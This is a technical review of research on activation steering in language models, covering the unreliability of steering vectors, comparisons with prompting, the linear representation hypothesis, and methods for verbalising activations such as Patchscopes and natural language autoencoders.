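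Only the instructions seemed to affect both self-description and behaviour. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also contains cues about quantity. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for such wording cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on the games remained for vectors from instructions, compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices. Part of what they removed may have been genuine, since turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in that game.

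Vectors derived from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they do not amount to a general direction for taking risks. The directions that change how the model describes itself are nearly independent of those that change its behaviour. Removing the components that one set shared with the other left 92–102% of the effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined the two kinds of vector, one for self-description and one for behaviour. Adding both moved self-description and behaviour in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model steered this way can describe itself as cautious while taking larger risks.

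### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average gain can hide prompts on which a steering vector backfires. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed that this often happens. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of questions. For each question, they measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, which has a negative slope if the vector backfires. In several of the sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. This contradicts the simplest theory of steering strength, which implies that steering shifts the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount.

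Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. The models were easier to steer towards some letters and words than others, although Tan and colleagues had made sure that "A" and "B", and "Yes" and "No", stood for the behaviour equally often, so the difference of means shouldn't have favoured any of them. This bias can reverse the effect of steering on some questions. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the behaviour and 0.8 to the log-odds of "Yes". The total shift towards the behaviour is 1.3 when "Yes" is the answer that shows it and −0.3 when "No" is. If the two cases are equally common, the average shift is still 0.5, although half the questions have moved the wrong way.

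The sets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, and they tended to remain easy when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt. Transfer was somewhat worse when the new instruction changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a practical limitation, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

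*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* confirmed in 2025 that steering can move a model the wrong way, testing Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions with seven types of prompt for producing the vector. Depending on the prompt type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of the test questions. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. In the six sets where steering worked best, the logit difference changed by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, which multiplies the odds by 8 to 23, but 9.5–22.5% of questions still showed a change in the wrong direction. These figures count even the smallest negative change, so the model may have kept the same answer on many of these questions.

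Some reversals are substantial, though. The vector that Luo and colleagues used against sycophancy raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average, but lowered it by 1.5 or more on at least 7 of the 128 test questions. A vector that made Qwen3-14B continue in French instead of English was far more consistent. It raised the score for that behaviour by 12.5 on average, and by at least 7 on all but 25 of 512 prompts.

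### Predicting which behaviours will steer

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether steering works best when the activations for and against a behaviour are far apart, which would help predict whether a vector will be reliable. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to narcissism to imitating Marie Curie, the correlation between distance and success was practically zero (−0.045).

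Across the 36 sets of questions in the 2025 study, steering tended to have a larger effect, and to push the model the wrong way on fewer questions, when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed closer to their average direction.

The steering vector is an average of the differences between paired activations, which helps reconcile these results. Suppose that these differences all have length L, and that their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is c. The steering vector then has length cL, because components in other directions cancel out. Two behaviours can therefore have equally large differences and still yield steering vectors of very different quality.

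Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis from the same project, compared the length of the typical difference with that of the steering vector. The difference was about twice as long as the vector for the behaviours that steered best and more than four times as long for the worst. By the formula, c is about 0.5 for the best and below 0.25 for the worst. The single differences were broadly similar in length across behaviours, though somewhat longer for those that steered well.

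The distance between the averages of two groups of activations can also predict how well steering works if it is divided by their spread along the steering direction. Two groups whose averages are 2 units apart hardly overlap if each has a spread of 0.5, but they overlap heavily if the spread is 4. Braun found that the ratio of distance to spread was again higher for behaviours that were easier to steer.

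This explanation may not account for all of the disagreement. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the example texts. The second would not measure geometry at all. If the measure was the length of the average difference, it should have partly reflected agreement. They also compared it with the final score for each trait rather than with the change steering produced, so a trait that the model already showed would count as easy to steer.

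Greater agreement between pairs doesn't necessarily make a vector better. Braun added an instruction and worked examples to every prompt used to build the vector, and the pairs then agreed so well that ten of them gave nearly the same vector as 500. But steering became no more reliable, probably because each pair now also contained the same difference in instructions, which averaging can't remove. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but it isn't worth maximising for its own sake. Greater agreement also raises A, so the vectors whose pairs agree best are the hardest to tell apart from label-shuffled controls.

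### Steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering is to prompt the model for the behaviour. Bas and Novak found that the better method depends on the target. A language model judged the replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9 for personality traits, and 71.3 and 69.4 for undesirable behaviours such as manipulation. For imitations of public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts about a person's life that an imitation needs. A name in the prompt lets the model retrieve those facts.

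Steered replies were also less relevant to the question, scoring an average of 44.0 compared with about 80 for prompted replies. But Bas and Novak steered at a single layer and tried strengths of up to 20, and the steering average may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, a larger comparison, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (October 2026) had nine models answer in a given language while showing a given behaviour, such as humour, formality or refusal. They tested 126 combinations of language and behaviour. The score is the harmonic mean of the marks for language, behaviour and relevance, so a low mark on any one of them lowers the score sharply. For example, the harmonic mean of 100 and 50 is 67, and the harmonic mean of 100 and 0 is 0.

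| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two vectors at constant strength | 49.6 |
| Two vectors, strengths trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Two vectors, strengths trained together | 82.5 |

In the second and fourth rows, a trained formula called a gate sets the strength of each vector based on the current activation, as in the contextual method of Hsu and colleagues. Gates trained separately have not been trained on activations that another vector has already changed. Training them together fixes this, and the two gates then often push in opposite directions along their vectors.

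Ordinary steering, which uses a constant strength, did much worse than prompting, especially in some languages. It scored 70.6 for English and 26.5 for Arabic, while prompting scored 73.3 and 69.2. For a single language or behaviour, steering with a gate did better than prompting in seven of the nine models and scored within two points of it in the other two.

The comparison between prompting and trained gates slightly favours the gates, because they learned from example replies that showed the wanted combination, while the prompt only described it. Fine-tuning a model on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The earlier results with random directions also suggest that much of the improvement may come from the trained strengths rather than the vectors.

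Steering towards two targets at once with constant strength greatly lowers a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across four such tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength and 41.6% with two. With gates, the averages were 68.1% for one vector and 63.9% for two.

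## Does a vector that works show how the model represents a concept?

Researchers tend to name steering vectors after their effects, so a vector that makes a model write more formally becomes "the formality vector". A steering experiment alone can't show that the model stores formality along that direction, though the name suggests it does. Using the name this way conflates four claims of increasing strength, which need different evidence.

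| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding v makes replies more formal. | Steered replies are more formal than unsteered ones, and than replies steered with control vectors. |
| The activation contains information about formality. | A classifier predicts formality from the activations of new texts. |
| The model uses this information. | Changing the information during an ordinary run changes the formality of the reply. |
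| v is the model's own representation of formality. | Tests rule out other vectors that would explain the same results. |

Evidence that an activation contains information usually comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

P(formal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

from an activation h. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant c to labelled texts. A probe can score well partly by memorising its training data, so Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained the same kind of probe on labels that they had assigned to words at random. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the activations.

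Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to cases in which a probe detects a concept accurately but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. A vector can also change behaviour without representing the relevant concept. The trained vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised mathematics scores mainly by making "To" the first word of the answer, which it could do without pointing along any direction that encodes mathematical information.

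A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both high for formal texts, but later layers use only the first. A probe can read formality from either number, yet changing the second has no effect on the output. To find out which number the model uses, a researcher has to change each one during an ordinary run and see whether the output changes.

### Many vectors with the same effect

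Even if an edit with v works every time, other vectors might work equally well. A small push δ to an activation changes the output by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. If n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that behaviour can't single out one steering vector.

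Suppose each activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the log-odds of a formal reply are 2h₁ − h₂, so J = (2 −1). Adding the vector n = (1, 2) doesn't change the log-odds, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. With v = (1, 0), every vector in this table raises the log-odds by 2.

| Vector | Change in log-odds | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 0) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 |
| v + n = (2, 2) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.71 |
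| v − n = (0, −2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
| v − 3n = (−2, −6) | −4 + 6 = 2 | −0.32 |

Someone who saw only the replies couldn't tell which of these vectors was in use. A difference of means could easily produce more than one of them, depending on the examples. One set might give (1, 0), and another might give (2, 2) because its texts also differ in something unrelated to formality.

The argument is weaker for real models than in this example, because their later layers aren't linear, so J changes from prompt to prompt. If J is (1 0) on a second prompt, v adds 1 to the log-odds and v + n adds 2, so we can distinguish the two vectors on that prompt. n is undetectable only if Jn = 0 on every prompt, which Venkatesh and Kurapath assume in their proof. Llama 3 also computes about 128,000 logits from an activation of 4,096 numbers, so there may be no nonzero vector that leaves every logit exactly unchanged.

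The argument is much stronger for a single score, such as the log-odds of a formal reply, because each test prompt then imposes only one condition on n. A test with 100 prompts still leaves at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions in which a small push has no effect on the score for any prompt.

### Testing perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a vector v, the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, and added it at the middle layer. Existing classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts. They then repeated the test with v plus a random vector at a right angle to it.

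They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| v against v plus a perpendicular vector (10 vectors per trait) | 0.06–0.19 |
| The same with 50 vectors per trait | 0.08–0.29 |
| v against the leading principal component of the same activations | at most 0.25 |
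| v against v plus a perpendicular vector, on familiar and new kinds of prompt | mostly small, but about 0.7 for two traits |

With 50 vectors, the average d was above 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of model and trait. The values of about 0.7 were for truthfulness and agreeableness, on prompts similar to those used to compute v. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to noisier classifier scores. But d is divided by the spread of the scores, so noise should lower it.

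In the comparison with principal components, the two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by a d of only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different directions can have the same effect. However, d would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much. Comparing replies steered with the principal component to unsteered replies would distinguish these explanations.

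The perpendicular vectors were random, so Jn need not be 0 for any of them. In a separate test on next-token logits, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as far as adding v did, and Llama's 54–84% as far. So v and v + n produced clearly different outputs that got similar scores for the trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that swapping v for a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further, but a swap should have a larger effect because it also removes v. For formality in Llama, adding v moved the logits by 119 and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by 64. If these two effects are at a right angle, a swap should move the logits by about √(119² + 64²) = 135. It moved them by 137, so this comparison is not evidence that perpendicular vectors are especially harmless.

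The main tests may also have been too weak, since they used perpendicular vectors of length 1. If v is much longer than that, adding such a vector hardly changes v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions matter. Activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, but 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, whatever the model. The directions in which activations vary may also differ from those that affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection.

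Their experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a trait score doesn't identify a unique vector. Luo and colleagues provide more direct evidence for this with a sycophancy test, in which a vector 73° from the original had almost three quarters of the original's effect.

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a more extreme case, in which 1,558 vectors, all at right angles to one another, made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. Each of the model's activations has 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The post found about three quarters of that maximum, and they can't all be the model's single direction for code.

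These vectors are also hard to explain with a simple linear response. Suppose adding a vector v raises the log-odds of writing code by w·v, where w is fixed, and all 1,558 vectors have the same length and effect. Then each has at most 1/√1,558 (2.5%) of the effect of the best vector of that length. Either the vectors are long enough to make up for this, or later layers respond to them nonlinearly.

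In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to test whether steering vectors encode the concepts they are meant to produce. Sparse autoencoders provide directions, called features, that researchers can label. If a steering vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be one of the vector's main components. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

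This is strong evidence against equating steering vectors with autoencoder features, but those features may not be the model's own concepts either. Joshi and colleagues point out that training an autoencoder to rebuild activations from a few features doesn't show that its features are the only possible ones.

### One direction for four tasks

While many vectors can produce one behaviour, Hewitt showed in November 2026 that one direction can produce several, depending on its strength. Hewitt directed the experiments at two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic had set out in 2024 as part of the linear representation hypothesis:

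- **Composition as addition:** a model represents several features together by adding their vectors. Feedback in an informal style, for example, is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informality.
- **Intensity as scaling:** the length of a feature's vector represents how strong the feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present. If a text is probably about Monday but might not be, the Monday vector is shorter.

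In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single direction v that steers for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a feature, adding more of v would produce more of the same feature. In the second experiment, v₁ steers for one task and v₂ for another, but v₁ + v₂ steers for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent on example replies. One task was to give replies a negative sentiment, for instance when the prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. A language model judged whether the replies were negative. If Lᵢ is the loss on task i, a natural objective for the first experiment is

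L₁(α₁v) + L₂(α₂v) + L₃(α₃v) + L₄(α₄v)

with the same v in every term. For the second it is L₁(v₁) + L₂(v₂) + L₃(v₁ + v₂).

Hewitt reports that each strength steers only for its own task. Without this selectivity, the result would not challenge the linear view, because a vector that encouraged all four behaviours at every strength could be the sum of four feature vectors.

A few neurons would be enough to produce this kind of selectivity. Let x be the activation's component along v, and suppose an MLP computes

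max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The result is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 upwards. A task that depends on this value would appear only at strengths around 2, and other neurons could respond to other ranges of strength.

Similar functions can make a sum of vectors behave differently from its parts. Let x₁ and x₂ be the components along v₁ and v₂, and let these three values trigger three tasks:

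max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The values are (1, 0, 0) with v₁ alone, (0, 1, 0) with v₂ alone, and (0, 0, 1) with both. The residual stream adds vectors together, but each layer computes its own contribution nonlinearly, so the combined effect of two vectors need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Some selectivity is possible even if every score changes linearly, because behaviours compete. Suppose the model can perform only one task per reply, v₁ changes the scores of three tasks by 10, −10 and 7, and v₂ changes them by −10, 10 and 7. After the softmax, v₁ gives the first task a probability of 95%, and v₂ does the same for the second. Adding both vectors changes the scores by 0, 0 and 14, so the model almost always performs the third task. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, because v₁ and v₂ are mixtures of feature vectors.

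Competition between tasks works as an explanation only if the tasks exclude one another, but a negative reply can have many other properties too. Measuring each task's log-odds separately at a range of steering strengths would help test this. If competition is the whole explanation, each task's log-odds should change linearly with strength.

Researchers already knew that steering vectors can work less well when combined. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) predicted that adding a direction for truthfulness to one for love would weaken both effects. Gurgurov and colleagues found that pairing a language vector with a behaviour vector also worked poorly at constant strength. Hewitt's result goes further because the combined vectors reliably produce a different effect.

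### The case for linear representations

A good deal of evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis. Linear probes can read many concepts from activations, and adding a fixed vector changes many behaviours in the intended direction. Bigelow and colleagues found that the log-odds of a persona rose almost linearly over a range of steering strengths. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models respond slightly more readily to differences of means than to mixtures of those differences, which suggests that the unmixed directions have some special status.

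Different layers also seem to use similar directions. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A vector added at an early layer could hardly have a consistent effect in later layers if each one encoded concepts in a completely different way.

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* also gives general reasons to expect linear structure, arguing that most abstractions may naturally be linear and easy to combine, and that real networks are far from the worst imaginable case.

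Methods based on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions have a mixed record. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe them as often brittle and usually not competitive with fine-tuning. Even when probes or steering succeed, this does not imply that the model represents every concept as a direction. Successful probes support the claim that activations contain certain information in an easily read form, and successful steering supports the claim that pushing activations in some directions has a regular effect within some range.

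The hypothesis also combines claims that can be true separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which a model stores features by adding vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover the features.

A model can represent features linearly even when a linear probe can't recover them exactly. For example, three feature vectors of equal length can lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so that f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0. If only one feature is present at a time, you can identify it by checking which vector the activation matches. But no linear probe w can give 1 for f₁ and 0 for both f₂ and f₃, because w·f₁ must equal −(w·f₂ + w·f₃), which would be 0.

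With more dimensions, the same approach can store many more features than the activation has numbers. Garg and colleagues note that about k log(m/k) numbers are enough to store m features if at most k are present at once and the decoder is allowed to be nonlinear.

Park and colleagues identify a further problem with steering by adding a probe's weights to an activation. Probe weights multiply activations, so they are a different kind of object from activations. Suppose we make the first number of every activation ten times as large and adjust the next layer so that the model's behaviour is unchanged. A difference of (1, 1) between two activations becomes (10, 1), while probe weights of (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same output. The two directions, which were identical before the change, now have a cosine similarity of only 0.2.

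Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, rather than to the activation itself. It then finds the activation that would produce the new average. Park and colleagues prove that, among all edits with the same effect on the probe's reading, this one changes the output distribution least, measured by KL divergence from the original.

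A test of dual steering on Gemma-3-4B used a sentence about costs to taxpayers that stopped at "to build and", and steered the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary addition gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly between the two verb forms. The proof covers only activations that determine the output probabilities directly, so it doesn't apply to the middle layers, where most steering takes place. But it shows that a good linear probe doesn't necessarily give the best direction for steering.

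### Are optimised vectors natural?

A defender of the hypothesis can object that Hewitt's vectors aren't features of the model. Gradient descent had thousands of numbers to adjust, and researchers have used a vector of similar size to make a model reproduce several pages of text. With that much freedom, it may trigger later layers in ways that ordinary text never does. A difference of means, by contrast, comes from activations that the model produced while processing text.

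Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than an optimised vector. The average of many activations is itself an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the model may never produce it on any text. Hewitt also points out that optimised vectors steer better. Hewitt argues that anyone who considers naturalness decisive should define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

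The point about averages is fair, but better steering isn't evidence that a vector is natural, because an optimised vector may steer better by not being limited to what the model does on its own. We could call a direction natural if activations vary along it in ordinary text, and a strength natural if it falls within the range of that variation. If the four strengths lay within the normal range along v, Hewitt's result would be much harder to dismiss. The preference that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured might offer another definition, although their searches also found directions that scored highly but didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

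The weak version of the hypothesis holds that models represent some concepts as directions, and Hewitt agrees that the experiments are compatible with it. The strong version holds that models represent all concepts this way. The experiments would refute it only if the trained vectors count as features of the model, which is the point in dispute. But they do undermine the common inference in steering research that a vector which produces a behaviour must be a feature that can be scaled and added like any other.

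Other counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis don't depend on optimised steering vectors. Hewitt cites a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues in which small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences learned a nonlinear, onion-like code for position. This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis that covers all neural networks, but those networks are quite unlike large language models. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one direction to represent, though linear probes can still read it.

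Steering results also vary between prompts more than they would if each concept were a single global direction. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes that each concept has a central axis surrounded by a plane in which only some sectors respond to steering. If so, the same vector could work on one prompt and fail on another.

### A handle on behaviour or an internal variable?

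Joshi and colleagues approach the question from causal inference, the study of what evidence can establish about causes. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels: association (whether two things occur together), intervention (what happens if someone changes one of them), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

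If a probe predicts a model's refusals from the activations at one layer, refusal is readable at that layer, but the model may not compute it there. An earlier layer might represent something else, such as how dangerous the request sounds, that affects both the activations and the refusal. If adding a vector causes refusals, the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but the vector may not be the model's refusal mechanism and may not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

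Steering therefore identifies a way to change the model's behaviour, but the result may be compatible with several candidates for the internal variable, the quantity that the model itself computes and uses. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. In the earlier example, v and v + n are in the same class as long as the only test is to add them and observe the log-odds.

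Two steering vectors that look the same under one test can differ under another. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because only one is magnetised. One such test replaces the activation's component along a vector with the corresponding component from another text, instead of adding a fixed amount.

Suppose an informal text has the activation (1, 1) and a formal one has (3, 1). The log-odds, 2h₁ − h₂, are then 1 for the informal text and 5 for the formal one. Replacing the informal text's component along v = (1, 0) with the formal text's changes (1, 1) to (3, 1) and raises the log-odds by 4, the full difference between the texts. Doing the same along v + n = (2, 2) changes (1, 1) to (2, 2) and raises the log-odds by only 1. Adding either vector to an activation raises the log-odds by the same amount, but only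 v captures how these texts differ.

Replacing only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, using the value from another text, can also mislead. Suppose one number in the activation differs between formal and informal texts but has no effect on the output, while a second number affects the output but is the same for both. If the direction combines the two, the difference in the first number can change the second, and so change the output, although the model never does this by itself. A researcher should therefore also replace the whole activation. In this example, that would have no effect, which would reveal the problem.

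If positive texts in a data set are always about holidays and negative ones about illness, no analysis of those texts can separate sentiment from topic. Joshi and colleagues' method, sparse shift autoencoders, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But the method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

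Researchers would therefore need texts in which formality changes while topic and length stay the same to argue that v is the model's own variable for formality. Removing the component along v from unsteered runs should make replies less sensitive to the formality of the prompt and leave other abilities intact. The size of that component in unsteered runs should also predict how formal a new reply will be, including in tasks unlike those used to find v. The risk-taking vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues tested fail this last requirement, because those that changed questionnaire answers left the model's choices in games almost unchanged.

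Some researchers consider such tests unnecessary if a method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss this position as "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results and gives up on explaining the model's internals. That is reasonable for someone who only wants more formal replies to the kinds of prompt already tested. But a developer who relies on a refusal vector to stop future jailbreaks needs some reason to expect that it will still work. Past successes don't provide one if they depended on features that the new prompts lack.

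## Can an activation be read to learn what its source context contained?

A linear probe tests only for a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a text is formal. Verbalisation is more open-ended because the researcher inserts an activation from a source context into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. If these descriptions are reliable, they could show what a steering signal carries over from its source, including properties the researcher didn't think to test for.

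### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced one method of this kind in *Patchscopes* (2024), and Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced another, SelfIE, in the same year. Both use patching. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, explain the procedure with an unusual vegetable:

1. Run the model on the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and store the activation of "broccoli" at some layer.
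2. Give the model the target prompt "The color of x is green or purple?", in which x is only a placeholder.
3. Replace the activation of x with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

The target prompt lists both colours but doesn't mention broccoli, so if the model reliably answers "purple" for purple broccoli and "green" for green broccoli, the inserted activation must encode the colour. SelfIE works similarly, with a prompt that asks the model to interpret the inserted activation.

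Neither method needs training if the same model produces and describes the activation. In a third method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues train the describing model to answer questions about activations. They give it the activations of every token in the source context.

### Guessing from general knowledge

The describing model is itself a language model, so it can add facts learned in its own training. If it outputs that the currency is the dollar, it may have decoded "dollar" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these possibilities. The paper defines privileged information as information that is available from a model's internal state but not from its input text.

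The first test was a benchmark used in earlier studies, with questions about currencies, the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations that stars belong to. In the baseline, the describing model received the source text and the question but no activation. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
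| Patchscopes, one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT, activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Source text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Good scores on this benchmark therefore don't require privileged information. But this doesn't show that the activations were uninformative, because the baseline had the source text, while the other methods had to recover the information they needed from the activations.

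A second experiment tested whether recovering the source text would be enough to answer the questions. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer-15 activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstruction and the question. When the reconstruction used the activations of all tokens, Llama scored 0.64 on average, the same as LIT. So LIT could have reached its score by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge. That would be enough to learn what the source context contained, but it would not show what the model had computed.

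To test which model's knowledge the descriptions reflect, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, then used describing models that hadn't been trained on them to answer questions about its activations. In one version of the biographies, each person's attributes fitted their name, so someone with an Italian-sounding name might come from Italy. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled among the people, so it had mostly been inferring the country from the name. In a third version, with invented names and attributes, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question.

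Patchscopes got 24% of favourite sports right in the shuffled version, but its scoring is generous. It tries the activation at each of the describing model's 32 layers and counts a success if any answer is right. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being right, at least one of the 32 would be right more than a quarter of the time.

The zero scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the invented facts, but those facts may not have been present in the particular activations tested. The model may retrieve a person's favourite food only when asked about it, or only in layers after the first 15, where the test stopped.

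In the more informative reverse test, a model trained on the invented people's biographies described activations from the target, an ordinary Llama model that had never seen those people. A faithful description would contain none of the invented facts, yet Patchscopes scored 0.37 on average and LIT 0.27. The scores were 0.35 and 0.24 when both models had learned the facts, so whether the target model knew them made practically no difference to the descriptions.

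### When "green" overrides "purple"

The describing model's learned associations can also override information that the activation does contain. Gong and colleagues tested four models on objects with a less common colour, such as purple broccoli. Patchscopes recovered the colour from the source prompt less often when the model strongly associated the object with one colour than when it had no clear association. The drop averaged 18.84% and ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%.

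Their remedy asks the same question twice, once with the activation in place of x and once with the ordinary word "broccoli". The second run shows what the model would answer from general knowledge. For each possible answer they then compute

new logit = (1 + α) × (logit with the activation) − α × (logit with the ordinary word)

Suppose the logits for "green" and "purple" are 5 and 4 with the activation, and 5 and 1 with the ordinary word. The model would answer "green", although the activation has raised the logit of "purple" by 3. Setting α = 1 adds that increase a second time, which gives 5 for "green" and 7 for "purple", so the model answers "purple". This adjustment improved the scores by up to a third, but it only works if the researcher already knows which word the activation came from.

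Another way to limit the influence of familiar phrases is to use the model only to suggest descriptions and to judge them separately. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) starts from the J-lens, which uses Jacobians averaged over many texts to estimate which single tokens an activation makes the model likely to produce. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens finds "black". The model then extends this to candidates such as "black hole". The researchers run each candidate through the model in a fixed prompt and compare the resulting activations with the original one, so that a phrase doesn't score well just because it is common.

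Across five models, this method put the right concept among its top ten readings for 36.6% of prompts. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates by hand, the method succeeded on at least 80% of prompts in every model. Most of the failures therefore happened because the method had left the right concept off its list.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

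Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, test a description by trying to reverse it. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces an estimate R(z) of the activation. Training makes the average squared error

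|h − R(z)|²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Both start as copies of the model under study. Without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the pair on summaries of the source texts by another Claude model. They measure success by the share of variance explained:

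1 − (average of |h − R(z)|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.75, the typical error is half the typical distance between an activation and the average.

The two models could have developed a private code that carries information a human reader can't see. To check, the researchers reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

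The reconstructor can also turn a description into a steering vector. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point. At a relative dose of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

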